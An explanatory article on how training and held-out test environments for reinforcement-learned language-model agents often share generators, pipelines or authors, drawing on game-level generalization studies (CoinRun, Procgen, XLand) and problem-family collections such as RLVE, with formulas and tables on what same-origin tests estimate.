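# Shared generators and authors between training and held-out environments for language-model agents

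## What does it mean for training and test environments to share an origin?

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps, issuing a command or calling a tool, reading the output, and choosing its next step. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Each attempt takes place in an environment, which is a program with a starting state, available actions, a task and a check on the result.

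Developers commonly hold some environments out of training and test the agent on them afterwards to see whether it has learned a general skill. These held-out environments usually share an origin with the training environments, meaning that both come from the same level or puzzle generator, the same language model with the same prompts, the same templates, or the same group of human writers. A good score on them is evidence that the agent did more than memorize its training set. It does not show that the agent would also do well in environments that somebody else made, though papers often report the result in words that suggest it does.

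### Environments, verifiers and rewards

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, model an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, a rule for what the agent observes, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. "Partially observable" means that the agent doesn't see the full state. For example, it may see the output of its last command but not the whole disk. Jiaxin Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, gives a more practical list: a task description, something that holds the state (a file system, a database), an interface for acting, a verifier, and the surrounding software that passes messages. The verifier is the code or model that decides whether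 the agent succeeded, and so sets the reward.

Many recent systems turn rewards into learning with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent makes several attempts at one task, and attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the update makes the steps of the successful attempts more probable. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task teaches nothing. Nothing in the formula depends on why an attempt succeeded. A sound method and a lucky guess at what the verifier expects earn the same credit.

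### Why developers mass-produce environments

Reinforcement learning needs a continuing supply of tasks, because an agent learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves. Hand-built benchmarks don't supply enough. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing benchmarks for terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer, contain hundreds of tasks at most. Buying more is expensive. Barber and Denain gathered input from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for a newsletter published by the research institute Epoch AI, and heard prices of mostly $200 to $2,000 per task. They also cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year.

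So developers write software that makes environments. A generator is a program that produces instances, which are concrete tasks or levels, from random parameters. All the instances that one generator or one template can produce form a family. A pipeline is the whole production process, including the prompts, the language models that write the tasks, the tests and the filters. (Usage in the industry is looser. Barber and Denain found that some people call a single container with one task an environment, while others mean a collection of many.)

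Automated pipelines can generate many environments at low cost. Gandhi and colleagues produced 3,255 terminal tasks, and Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SETA*, released 4,567. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, made 3,300 environments at one to three cents each. The related-work section of *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) lists seven works from 2026 alone that synthesize terminal environments from scratch. Once such a pipeline is running, the cheapest way to get a test set is to hold out some of its output.

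### One file-handling task, from generator to reward

Shen, Huang and colleagues document one task in enough detail to follow it through their pipeline. Its identifier shows that it came from Ask Ubuntu, a help forum for Linux users. A language-model agent turns a forum question and its accepted answer into a draft specification. A second agent turns the draft into a written instruction, a recipe for building the container (an isolated Linux system), a reference solution and a set of tests. For this task, another agent then rewrote the finished version into a variant of different difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 did the writing for the whole dataset.

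The resulting instruction asks for a shell script that compresses each project folder into its own archive, deletes archives over a size limit, and writes a report in JSON, a structured text format. Two mechanical checks follow. With no work done, every test must fail, and after the reference solution has run, every test must pass. Then an agent attempts the task in the container, and when it stops, the tests inspect the files it has left behind. The reward is

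$$r = \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{total tests}} + 0.2 \cdot [\text{all tests passed}],$$

so that eight passes out of ten earn 0.8 and ten out of ten earn 1.2. Other pipelines use a plain pass or fail. In *Meta-Task* (2026), the test script writes a 1 or a 0 into a reward file, and that digit is the reward.

The archiving task passed both mechanical checks but was still broken. Five attempts by GPT-5.4 all failed the same two tests. The instruction asked for counts of archived and skipped projects without naming the fields, while the tests required the exact names `archived_successfully` and `skipped_oversized`, the status value "ok", and entry names ending in ".zip". The attempts used the field names `successfully_archived` and `skipped`, the status values "success" or "archived", and entry names without the ending. One agent had written both the solution and the tests, so the two matched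 on choices that the instruction never stated.

Shen, Huang and colleagues caught this flaw with a separate language-model judge that examines tasks every attempt has failed. The judge threw out 94 tasks, around 2%. But if one attempt in eight had happened to use the expected names, the task would have looked difficult but valid, the judge would not have examined it, and GRPO would have reinforced those names. An agent trained on enough such tasks could learn the style of the model that wrote them, and a held-out task written by the same model would reward that style again.

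### Four levels of holding out

A test set can stand at very different distances from the training set. Four levels cover most of what papers do.

1. New instances of a trained family. The template stays and the parameters change. Shen, Fan and colleagues treat a family $f$ of decision problems (stock control, routing and so on) as a probability distribution $P_f$, and one draw from it fixes one problem. Their nearest test uses fresh draws from the three families in the training set.
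2. New families from the same pipeline. The same paper tests on eight families that the agent never trained on. One frozen language model still wrapped each of these problems in a set of tools, took its setting from the same collection of documents, and left the scoring to the same formula.
3. Environments from another pipeline. Gandhi and colleagues score their agents on the development set of OpenThinker, a separate project on terminal agents.
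4. Environments written by people unconnected with the training set. Gandhi and colleagues use Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that people curated by hand and released after the training tasks already existed.

Environments built by different pipelines can still share source material, which makes them easy to mistake for the work of unconnected authors. SETA draws some of its tasks from NL2Bash, a dataset of shell commands with plain-English descriptions, and Gandhi and colleagues report that the OpenThinker project's reinforcement-learning tasks also come from NL2Bash. Training on one and testing on the other would change the pipeline but not the source. *LegoEnv* (2026) discloses a small leak of this kind: eight of its environments, 0.15% of the corpus, use a tool catalogue from version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and version 4 is one of its outside tests.

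Training and test environments can also share authors. Shen, Fan and colleagues report their most striking outside result on E-Commerce Bench, a simulated year of running online shops, where the trained agent ended with 3.4 times the base model's balance. Eight of the training paper's nine authors also wrote that benchmark. The benchmark shares no instances or interfaces with the training set, and the overlap in authors does not make the result wrong. But it makes the test less independent than the paper's other two outside benchmarks, which have different authors and on which the gains were smaller.

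The labels in published papers don't match these distinctions. In their abstract, Gandhi and colleagues call both a development set from their own pipeline and human-curated benchmarks "held-out". In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), the held-out test consists of new instances of four chore types in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) refers to two other chore types in the same simulator. Shen, Fan and colleagues label their unseen families "near-OOD" and "far-OOD", although all of them come from the pipeline that made the training set. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) uses "OOD" to mean "out-of-domain", and its agents train in one environment and are tested in the others.

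The word "generalization" is just as imprecise. One experiment in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies only task difficulty within a single environment. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) reports results on unseen ALFWorld environments and on WebShop, an online-shopping simulator, in the same generalization table. Readers learn very little from a claim that an agent "improved out of distribution" unless they also know who made the test.

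### What a same-origin test estimates

Let $S(\pi, E)$ be the expected score, between 0 and 1, of agent $\pi$ in environment $E$. An origin defines a probability distribution $G$ over environments: those it could produce, each with some chance of coming out. (For a group of human authors this is an idealization, but a useful one.) A same-origin test draws $n$ environments from $G$ and averages the scores. Call the average $\hat{J}_n$. What it estimates is

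$$J_G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{E \sim G}\,[S(\pi, E)].$$

The claim that a paper goes on to make usually concerns a wider target distribution $T$, for instance "terminal work" or "tool use", and so concerns $J_T(\pi)$, the same expectation with $T$ in place of $G$. The error splits into two parts:

$$\hat{J}_n - J_T = (\hat{J}_n - J_G) + (J_G - J_T).$$

The first part is sampling error. For pass/fail scores its standard deviation is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so it shrinks as the test grows. The second part does not depend on $n$. If an agent's true score is 0.60 under $G$ and 0.40 under $T$, a test of 100 environments from $G$ gives about 0.60, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With 10,000 environments the standard deviation falls to about 0.005, but the result still overestimates the score under $T$ by about 0.20.

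Most papers report a gain, the score after training minus the score before it on the same test. The same reasoning applies to gains, except that if $T$ is harder than $G$ by the same number of points before and after training, that difference cancels. The remaining difference is how much more training helped under $G$ than under $T$. Shared origin may not explain all of it, because difficulty and topic can also change how much training helps.

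The trouble is worst where $T$ reaches beyond the support of $G$, the set of environments that the origin can produce at all. Suppose a share $w$ of the target lies outside the support, and the agent averages $J_{\text{in}}$ on the part inside. Then all that anyone can say without further assumptions is

$$(1-w)\,J_{\text{in}} \;\le\; J_T \;\le\; (1-w)\,J_{\text{in}} + w.$$

With $w = 0.3$ and $J_{\text{in}} = 0.6$, the true score could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.72, and more draws from $G$ cannot narrow that range.

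Real pipelines have edges of this kind. Gandhi and colleagues use a solver filter, which keeps only tasks that a chosen strong model can solve. They gave OpenAI's o3 model 16 attempts at each candidate task and dropped those it failed every time, about half of the total. Some of the dropped tasks were defective, but others may have been too hard for o3. Tasks that hard lie outside the support of both the training set and any test set that passes through the same filter, a ceiling that Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge. They also write that their tasks resemble competitive programming problems more than the vague requests people make, so the tasks cover part of ordinary terminal use thinly at best.

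### Two intuitions about the held-out split

One intuition is that a held-out split is a fair test. The agent has never seen these environments, so it cannot have memorized them, and the split gives an unbiased estimate of $J_G$. If the pipeline varies its tasks enough, whatever works across all of them should mostly be real skill, because a trick that depends on one task's details would fail on the next. Researchers who train agents on video games with program-generated levels have relied on this reasoning since before language-model agents existed.

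The opposite intuition is that the holdout repeats whatever the agent has overfitted to. Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments, argues that an agent can exploit any consistent feature of its training environments, such as their tools, grader or task templates, and that an overfitted agent will keep scoring well on a holdout with the same features. Surge AI therefore uses its own holdout only to check that the training pipeline works, and looks to outside benchmarks for evidence of transfer.

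Surge AI has an interest in this argument because it makes money when laboratories believe that its environments teach skills that carry over. The post that dismisses the holdout also reports gains on three outside benchmarks, all smaller than the gain on the holdout. The largest of these gains is on Toolathlon, and the training collection is named "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon". Surge AI describes the two as disjoint, but the shared name suggests that the collection was at least modeled on the benchmark.

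People with no environments to sell have made similar arguments, though. Zhang warns in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* that scores on synthesized tasks are easy to inflate and that transfer to a human-curated benchmark is what counts. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue for producing many more environments in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, but they list overfitting to the artifacts of a synthetic suite among the objections to their position.

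The two intuitions lead to different predictions. If the held-out split measures general skill, the gains under $G$ and $T$ should stay close throughout training, after adjusting for difficulty. If the split repeats the overfitting, the gain under $G$ should exceed the gain under $T$ by a margin that grows with further training, because the agent has had more time to find features that only $G$ rewards.

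## What did procedurally generated game levels show?

Before language-model agents existed, researchers tested both intuitions by training agents on video games, a setting that is easier to inspect. A level generator is a short program, so a reader can work out which levels it can produce. The agents were small neural networks that started from random weights, so they learned everything they could do from their training levels.

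### Fixed levels and memorization

In 2018, researchers still customarily trained an agent on a video game and reported its score on the same levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) set out to change this practice in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can do well on such a test by memorizing the levels. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, using a simple version of Zelda with five human-designed levels. The player fetches a key, leaves through a door and earns extra points for killing enemies. Agents trained only on level 0 scored 6.97 there, out of a possible 8. On the other four levels they scored −0.45, −0.53, 0.07 and −0.58, and an agent pressing buttons at random did better on three of them.

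Training on a few more levels helped only a little. Agents that trained on four of the five levels scored between 6.95 and 8.17 on those, but 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth. A public competition run on the same game framework gave entrants two levels per game and kept three hidden. *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2020) reports that even the best entries did no better on the evaluation than an agent acting at random. This is overfitting, in which an agent learns details of its training levels that don't recur in new ones.

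### CoinRun, Procgen and the split by seed

To fix this, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues wrote CoinRun, a game that replaces the handful of levels with a program that makes as many as the researcher wants. The character starts at the far left of a level, a single coin lies at the far right, and obstacles that kill on contact stand between them. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward. (Later researchers studied whether agents learn to seek the coin or simply to run right.) A seed, a number that fixes every random choice the generator makes, determines the whole level, including its difficulty, the number and height of its sections, and how often obstacles appear. There are $2^{32}$ seeds.

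A researcher can easily keep training and test levels separate by generating them from different seeds. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on a fresh level in every episode, each for 256 million timesteps, and repeated the whole experiment five times. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 99.4 out of 100 on those levels and 66.6 on unseen ones. With 500 training levels the unseen score was 80.3, and with 4,000 it was 95.9, against 97.7 in training. Agents with unlimited levels scored 98.1 in training and 98.3 on the test, so they showed no gap. These figures are for the better of two network designs. The weaker one still showed a gap at 16,000 levels.

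The number of levels an agent needs depends heavily on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 16,000 mazes scored 99.2 on those and 87.5 on new ones, and the gap didn't close until about 128,000 mazes. Standard measures against overfitting, such as penalizing large weights or masking random patches of the screen, also narrowed the gap in CoinRun.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the method to sixteen games, including CoinRun, in a benchmark called Procgen. Their protocol trains an agent on 500 levels of one game, or 200 on the easy setting, and tests it on the full distribution of that game's levels. They also varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance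 took as many as 10,000 levels.

An experiment in the same paper shows how misleading a training score can be. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues put the levels in a fixed order. The agent always began on the first level, moved to the next when it succeeded, and started over when it failed. It could in principle reach any number of levels, but it rarely got beyond the twentieth. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, and their training scores rose. But tests with the levels in shuffled order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

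An agent's score can fall when it moves from its training levels to the generator's full distribution, and fall again when it moves to levels from elsewhere. The first drop comes from memorizing levels. The CoinRun and Procgen experiments measured it well and showed that it disappears with enough training levels. As Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues point out, an agent that sees a new level every episode cannot overfit to any subset of levels. It can still overfit to the generator, but this appears only in the second drop, which a split by seed cannot measure. Most of these games had no levels made without the generator, so the second drop could not be measured for them.

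### Justesen and colleagues: one generator, five human levels

Justesen and colleagues, whose paper came out some months before CoinRun, tested whether agents trained on generated levels could play levels that people had designed for the same game.

The researchers used four arcade games. In Boulderdash the player digs for gems under falling boulders. In Frogs, a version of Frogger, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top. In Solarfox the player moves constantly, collecting gems and dodging fire. The fourth game is the Zelda described above. The researchers wrote a generator for each game after studying what the human-designed levels contained. The Frogs generator, for example, puts the player in the lowest empty row and the goal in the highest, makes each row between them a road, a river or forest, and adds cars to the roads and logs to the rivers. A difficulty setting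 between 0 and 1 makes levels larger in some games, adds more enemies or objects, and complicates the layout. The researchers estimated that each generator could make around $10^8$ different levels at low difficulty and $10^{24}$ at high difficulty.

The agents played a new level in every episode. One training regime kept the difficulty at 1. Another started it at 0, raised it by 0.01 after each win and lowered it by 0.01 after each loss. Justesen and colleagues usually trained four agents per regime and tested each one 30 times on generated levels of difficulty 0.5, generated levels of difficulty 1, and the five human-designed levels. The table gives the results for the regime that worked better in each game. The percentages are calculated from the paper's scores, with the scores on the five human-designed levels added together.

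| Game | Difficulty in training | Score on generated levels (difficulty 1) | Scores on the five human levels | Maximum on the human levels | Share of maximum: generated, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | rising | 0.57 of 1.00 | 0.00 on all five | 1.00 on all five | 57%, 0% |
| Solarfox | fixed at 1 | 32.43 of 51.83 | 22.00, 21.83, 26.00, 43.96, 28.16 | 32, 32, 34, 70, 62 | 63%, 62% |
| Zelda | rising | 4.51 of 6.87 | 2.71, 3.74, 2.84, 1.90, 0.88 | 8, 8, 8, 10, 8 | 66%, 29% |
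| Boulderdash | fixed at 1 | 8.32 of 29.80 | 5.39, 10.28, 5.85, 5.08, 8.27 | 48, 52, 58, 48, 44 | 28%, 14% |

The gap between generated and human-designed levels was largest in Frogs, where the agents won 81% of generated levels at difficulty 0.5 and 57% at difficulty 1, but none of the human-designed ones. In Solarfox, the agent's score did not drop on the human-designed levels. In Zelda and Boulderdash, the agents did clearly better than random play on the human-designed levels, but their scores, as a share of the maximum, fell by half or more.

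The agents in the first three rows of the table scored similarly on generated levels, reaching 57%, 63% and 66% of the maximum. On human levels, they reached 0%, 62% and 29%. The scores on generated levels could not have predicted which agents would transfer.

Justesen and colleagues call this "overfitting on a higher level", because the agents fit the distribution that the levels come from instead of memorizing individual levels. To see whether the generators had missed something, the researchers generated 1,000 levels of difficulty 1 for each game, added the human levels, compressed every level map to two numbers and looked for clusters. In Boulderdash, all five human levels lay far from the generated ones, probably because people had left a fixed amount of open space while the generator made varied caves. In Frogs, one human level had a river on the starting row, which the generator could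 not produce.

The clusters don't explain all of the results. The other four Frogs levels lay close to a small group of generated levels, and the agents failed on them just as completely. Justesen and colleagues say they don't know exactly why. In Zelda, the human levels fell within the single cluster of generated ones, yet the share of levels the agents won still dropped by more than half. Levels that look alike on a coarse map can still require different play.

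The best transfer result, Solarfox, rests on only one training run, while the other games had four. Some of the loss in Zelda may come from the human levels being harder, since they offer more points and the generator's difficulty setting has no exact counterpart in them. A comparison within the Zelda results partly avoids this problem by holding the test fixed and changing only the training. After 60 million steps, agents trained on four human levels scored 1.91 on the fifth human level, while agents trained on endless generated levels of rising difficulty scored 0.96. On generated levels of difficulty 1, the human-level agents scored 2.37 and the generated-level agents scored 4.28. Each group did better on levels from the same source as its training levels, even though one group had seen four levels and the other a new one every episode. This result shouldn't carry much weight alone, because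 it involves a single held-out human level and a small difference in points, but it is what the overfitting account predicts.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues knew of this work and noted that success on human-designed levels depends strongly on the generator used in training. But they tested their CoinRun agents only on generated levels.

### What a seed cannot test

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) catalogued 55 environments for testing a policy, without further learning, on situations it had not trained on. It describes each environment as a collection of related tasks, each identified by a context. In Procgen the context is the seed, while in a physics simulation it might be the values of friction and gravity.

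In black-box generation, the researcher chooses only a seed, which determines the layout, enemies and colors together. The level from seed 17 is not between those from seeds 16 and 18 in any useful sense. In controllable generation, the researcher sets such factors directly. Twenty-one of the 55 environments used black-box generation, some of them in combination with controllable factors.

Kirk and colleagues argue that the only real choice in designing a test with a purely black-box generator is how many levels to train on: one, a small set, or all but a few held-out seeds. Procgen uses a small set. Many other benchmarks hold out a few seeds, which Kirk and colleagues say tests for little beyond memorization. They still recommend this approach as the default for all of reinforcement learning, because the older habit of testing on the training environment was worse.

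Controllable factors allow tests with more content. Suppose that an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and also with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Three kinds of test are then possible:

- Friction 0.5 with gravity 1 is interpolation, since the agent has trained there.
- Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.9 is a new combination of values that the agent has met separately.
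- Friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values lie outside the training range.

An agent may pass some of these tests and fail others, and which ones it passes shows what it has learned. A seed split can't show this unless someone labels the generated levels afterwards or takes the generator apart to expose its factors. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that combine generated detail, for variety, with factors that the researcher controls. One of their examples is MiniHack, a toolkit for building small dungeon games, which lets the researcher specify a whole level or randomize any part of it.

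They also warn that the train-test gap can mislead, because an agent that plays at random in both settings has a gap of zero. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues had seen this in Procgen, where a few games had small gaps only because the agents played badly on both training and test levels.

### XLand: hand-written tasks as a second test

In the same year, a team at DeepMind built the largest generated world of this period. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D space in which the terrain, objects, other players and rules of the game all vary. Short logical formulas define the goals, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. A game lasts 900 timesteps, and a player earns one point for each timestep in which its goal is met. The team estimated that these formulas yield more than $10^{37}$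 distinct two-player games.

XLand varies the rules as well as the layout, whereas a Procgen agent always plays the game it trained on. The main test set held 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each played with seven different sets of co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The team generated the training tasks in much the same way and excluded any that matched a test task. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, and the rest were impossible for people too. This result is for test tasks with the same origin as the training tasks, and the bar is low, since one rewarded timestep out of 900 is enough to count.

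The paper stands out for a second test set of 42 tasks, which the team wrote by hand and kept out of training. They include Capture the Flag, Hide and Seek and King of the Hill, translated into XLand's objects and rules. Many are tasks that the generator would produce extremely rarely or never. The agent averaged 585 points across all 42 tasks. No task allows more than 900 points, so the agent earned at least 65% of the best possible score.

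One probe world lay outside the training generator's support. Its goal was on an upper floor with no ramp leading up, whereas the generator's placement rules always kept the playable regions connected. The agent threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with its gadget, and walked up. Stooke and colleagues say that the throwing may have been a search for a ramp, or a habit of moving objects around when the agent has no plan. The episode shows that an agent can succeed outside its generator's support, but one filmed success doesn't give a success rate.

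XLand is better evidence for training on generated tasks than Procgen is, but it doesn't show how much of its score the agent kept when it moved from generated to hand-written tasks. The 95% is the share of tasks on which the agent earned any reward, while the 585 is an average number of points, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The hand-written tasks also share their physics, controls, goal vocabulary and designers with the training set. Hide and Seek was not a training game, but the agent had often played games in which its goal was to see the other player.

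### Seeds and generators since 2025

Splitting training and test levels by seed is still common. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and scored them on 500 unseen levels from the same generator. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) guards against lucky starting positions by running each candidate policy on several random seeds and keeping the lowest score. However, all of those seeds use the same generator, which by design never produces an unwinnable scene.

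A design closer to what Justesen and colleagues did trains policies on several generators and tests each policy across them. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) studies navigation, in which an agent must cross a map without hitting anything. It uses four map generators: sparse obstacles, mazes, graphs, and a tile-matching method called wave function collapse. It trains one specialist policy on each generator for 100 million steps and a fifth policy on all four in equal shares, then evaluates the policies across the different kinds of map. The results of such an experiment form a grid, with training generators as rows, test generators as columns, and the specialists' same-origin scores on the diagonal. If the maze specialist beats the other specialists on mazes, the gap measures how much training on the maze generator helps on its own maps, with test difficulty held constant.

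The fifth policy also matters because it shows whether variety among generators can achieve what variety within one generator can't. All four generators in the study share one simulator and some settings, such as the clearance around the start and the goal, so even testing a policy on a different generator from the one it was trained on is not a fully independent test.

### How far the analogy with agent environments reaches

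*DiscoGen* (2026) applies the lesson from games to language-model agents. It generates machine-learning research tasks from a small number of configuration variables, and it cites Procgen as evidence that training on many generated levels makes agents generalize over a distribution instead of fitting the levels they have seen. Procgen did find this, but only for the distribution that the generator defines.

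Like a level generator, a pipeline that writes terminal tasks defines one distribution and can supply as many samples as its owner will pay for. More samples reduce memorization in both cases.

Thresholds such as Procgen's 10,000 levels don't carry over to language-model agents, so training on a few thousand terminal tasks doesn't by itself imply memorization. CoinRun agents with unlimited levels got through about two million levels in 256 million timesteps, or roughly 128 steps per level. At that pace, an agent with 100 training levels replays each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels replays each one more than 100 times. A language-model agent that trains on each task ten times has far fewer chances to memorize it. Memorizing individual tasks is therefore probably a smaller problem for language-model agents than it was for game agents, which would make overfitting to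 the pipeline the larger share of any remaining gap.

Pretraining makes a bigger difference. Kirk and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning from scratch to succeed on entirely unseen values, and that an agent needs prior knowledge for that, for instance from related environments. A language model has a great deal of prior knowledge before its first training task. The zero in Frogs is therefore too pessimistic a forecast for language-model agents, which can usually do part of an outside benchmark before the training begins. Their failure would look different, because an agent could keep all its old ability on outside tasks while everything it gained in training came from features of the pipeline. Its outside score would then stay flat while its held-out score rose, and the developer would see no collapse that signaled the problem.

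If the generator is a language model, nobody can determine its support by inspecting its rules. Justesen and colleagues could explain why no generated Frogs level started on a river, because a rule in their program placed the player on an empty row. A language model has no such rule. It could in principle write almost any task, so its support is formally enormous, but it may write some ordinary kinds of task so rarely that no sample of practical size includes one. The bound from the previous section doesn't account for these missing tasks, because it depends on the share of the target outside the support, which is formally close to zero.

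Success is also checked differently. In CoinRun, one game engine applies the same correct rule in every level to decide whether the character has touched the coin. In a language-model pipeline, the model often writes a separate verifier for each task, as in the archiving task, whose tests required field names that the instruction never gave. The tasks' origin then affects what earns reward as well as what the agent sees, which creates a way to overfit that was absent from the game experiments.

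In one respect, held-out tests for language-model agents are stronger than Procgen's. A held-out Procgen level has the same rules, controls and artwork as the training levels, and only the arrangement is new. A held-out agent environment can have its own files, instructions and tests, and sometimes its own tools. Holding one out is closer to holding out a whole game. Procgen's protocol never did that, and XLand did it only within one engine and one vocabulary of goals.

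## Does holding out whole problem families remove the shared origin?

Holding out a whole problem family removes only part of the shared origin, namely the template and code behind that kind of problem. The same people still wrote both the held-out family and the training families, usually from the same sources and with the same habits. This is easy to see in collections of hand-written generators, whose rules are ordinary programs that anyone can read. Most problems in these collections need only a single reply and no tools, so they are simpler than the terminal tasks described earlier.

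### Template, problem generator and verifier

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a triple $E = (I, \mathcal{P}, R)$, where $I$ is an input template, $\mathcal{P}$ a problem generator and $R$ a verifier. Each environment is a whole problem family, since it can produce any number of problems.

In their sorting family, for example, the template is a prompt to sort a list of numbers in ascending order and write the answer on one line, separated by spaces. The generator fills in the list, whose length grows roughly as $3 \times 1.1^d$ with the difficulty level $d$, from 3 numbers at level 0 to about 20 at level 20. The verifier gives −1 to an answer it can't parse and −0.5 to a list of the wrong length. Otherwise the reward is $(x/N)^{10}$, where $x$ of the $N$ positions are correct. If the model swaps two numbers in a list of ten, eight positions are correct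 and the reward is about 0.11.

Every problem in this family has the same wording, gives the list before the instruction, and requires the answer in the same form. The numbers also fall within ranges the programmer chose.

Some features also recur across families. Of the six templates that Zeng and colleagues print in full, four put the answer instructions under the heading "Output Format", and all six have verifiers that give −1 to an answer they can't parse. A model that learns these conventions in one family can use them in another, including a held-out one.

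### What GSM-Symbolic showed about templates

Researchers studied how templates affect mathematics tests before they trained models on large collections of generators. GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024, turns 100 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, into templates. According to *LPDS* (2026), each template specifies the variables, their constraints and the solution steps, while names, numbers and other details vary. Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each problem and tested 25 models. Accuracy fell consistently on the variants, which the researchers took as evidence that the models were not reasoning logically. In another version of the test, adding one clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

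Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of the models, using statistics that allow some problems to be harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change in performance. The variants contained larger numbers than the original problems, and controlling for this explained half of those 8 cases. Some of the apparent failure of reasoning was therefore due to the number range, which is easy to overlook in a template.

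Results on newer models support the same conclusion. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that every model tested did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the full GSM8K test set, but part of the drop could come from the choice of the 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic is built from. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses the same 100 problems and finds that changes of format and wording have little effect on stronger models. When the researchers added distracting context, only GPT-4o mini's accuracy collapsed.

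Changes to the difficulty settings matter much more, even for models trained to reason at length before answering. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of over 100 generators with adjustable settings. Moving from the easy to the hard settings cut the score of OpenAI's o3-mini by 71.9% on code tasks and 33.8% on graph problems. DeepSeek-R1's scores on the same tasks fell by 61.8% and 29.6%, respectively.

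These experiments show that a new template with a harder range can lower scores without any overfitting. They tested models as their developers had released them, so they don't show how sensitive a model becomes after thousands of training steps on one template.

### RLVE's 50 held-out families

Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 problem families by hand. They adapted many from programming contests and based others on mathematical operations, optimization, classical algorithms, logic puzzles, and problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. To test generalization, they picked 50 families at random and generated 50 problems from each, at difficulty levels 0 to 4. They call these 2,500 problems out-of-distribution.

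Zeng and colleagues chose 256 of the other 350 families at random for training and built three smaller collections from them. The smallest contains only multiplication. The next adds division, sorting and a game called EuclidGame, and the third has 16 families. They trained four models separately on each of the four collections with the same setup. Every model's accuracy on the held-out families was higher with each larger collection. They show this as curves and don't quantify the improvement in their discussion.

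The result is still informative, because a lack of data can't explain it. The multiplication family alone can produce unlimited problems, so the larger collections must have helped by adding variety.

The gain on outside benchmarks comes from a separate run. Zeng and colleagues started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of training. They trained it on all 400 families and tested it on six outside benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic. The average score rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours, while 3,600 more hours of the original training added only 0.49 points. Training on hand-written generators therefore improved the model on problems written by other people. But this run also trained on the 50 test families, so it has no held-out gain to compare with the 3.37 points.

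### What a random choice of families can and cannot show

Because the choice was random, the 50 test families are a fair sample of the 400. A rising score on them is good evidence that training on some of this team's families helps with the rest. That rules out memorized problems, and it rules out skills that work with only one template. (The 2,500 problems are worth far fewer than 2,500 independent tests, because they come from only 50 families.)

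A random choice can't show how a model would do on families that another team would have written. It also tends to put close relatives on opposite sides of the split. The published lists contain several pairs that look closely related from their names:

| Held out | In the training collection of 256 |
|---|---|
| CountdownClose | CountdownEqual |
| SkyscraperPuzzle | SkyscraperSumPuzzle |
| MinimumSpanningTree | MinimumSpanningTreeCounting |
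| SubgraphIsomorphism | GraphIsomorphism |

This is what chance would produce, since a held-out family's one close relative among the other 399 would have a 64% chance (256/399) of being in the training collection. A stricter test would hold out a whole group by rule, such as every graph problem or everything adapted from a programming contest. The held-out problems would still have the same authors, but the model would have fewer related problems to learn from.

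### Reasoning Gym: near tasks, far tasks and outside benchmarks

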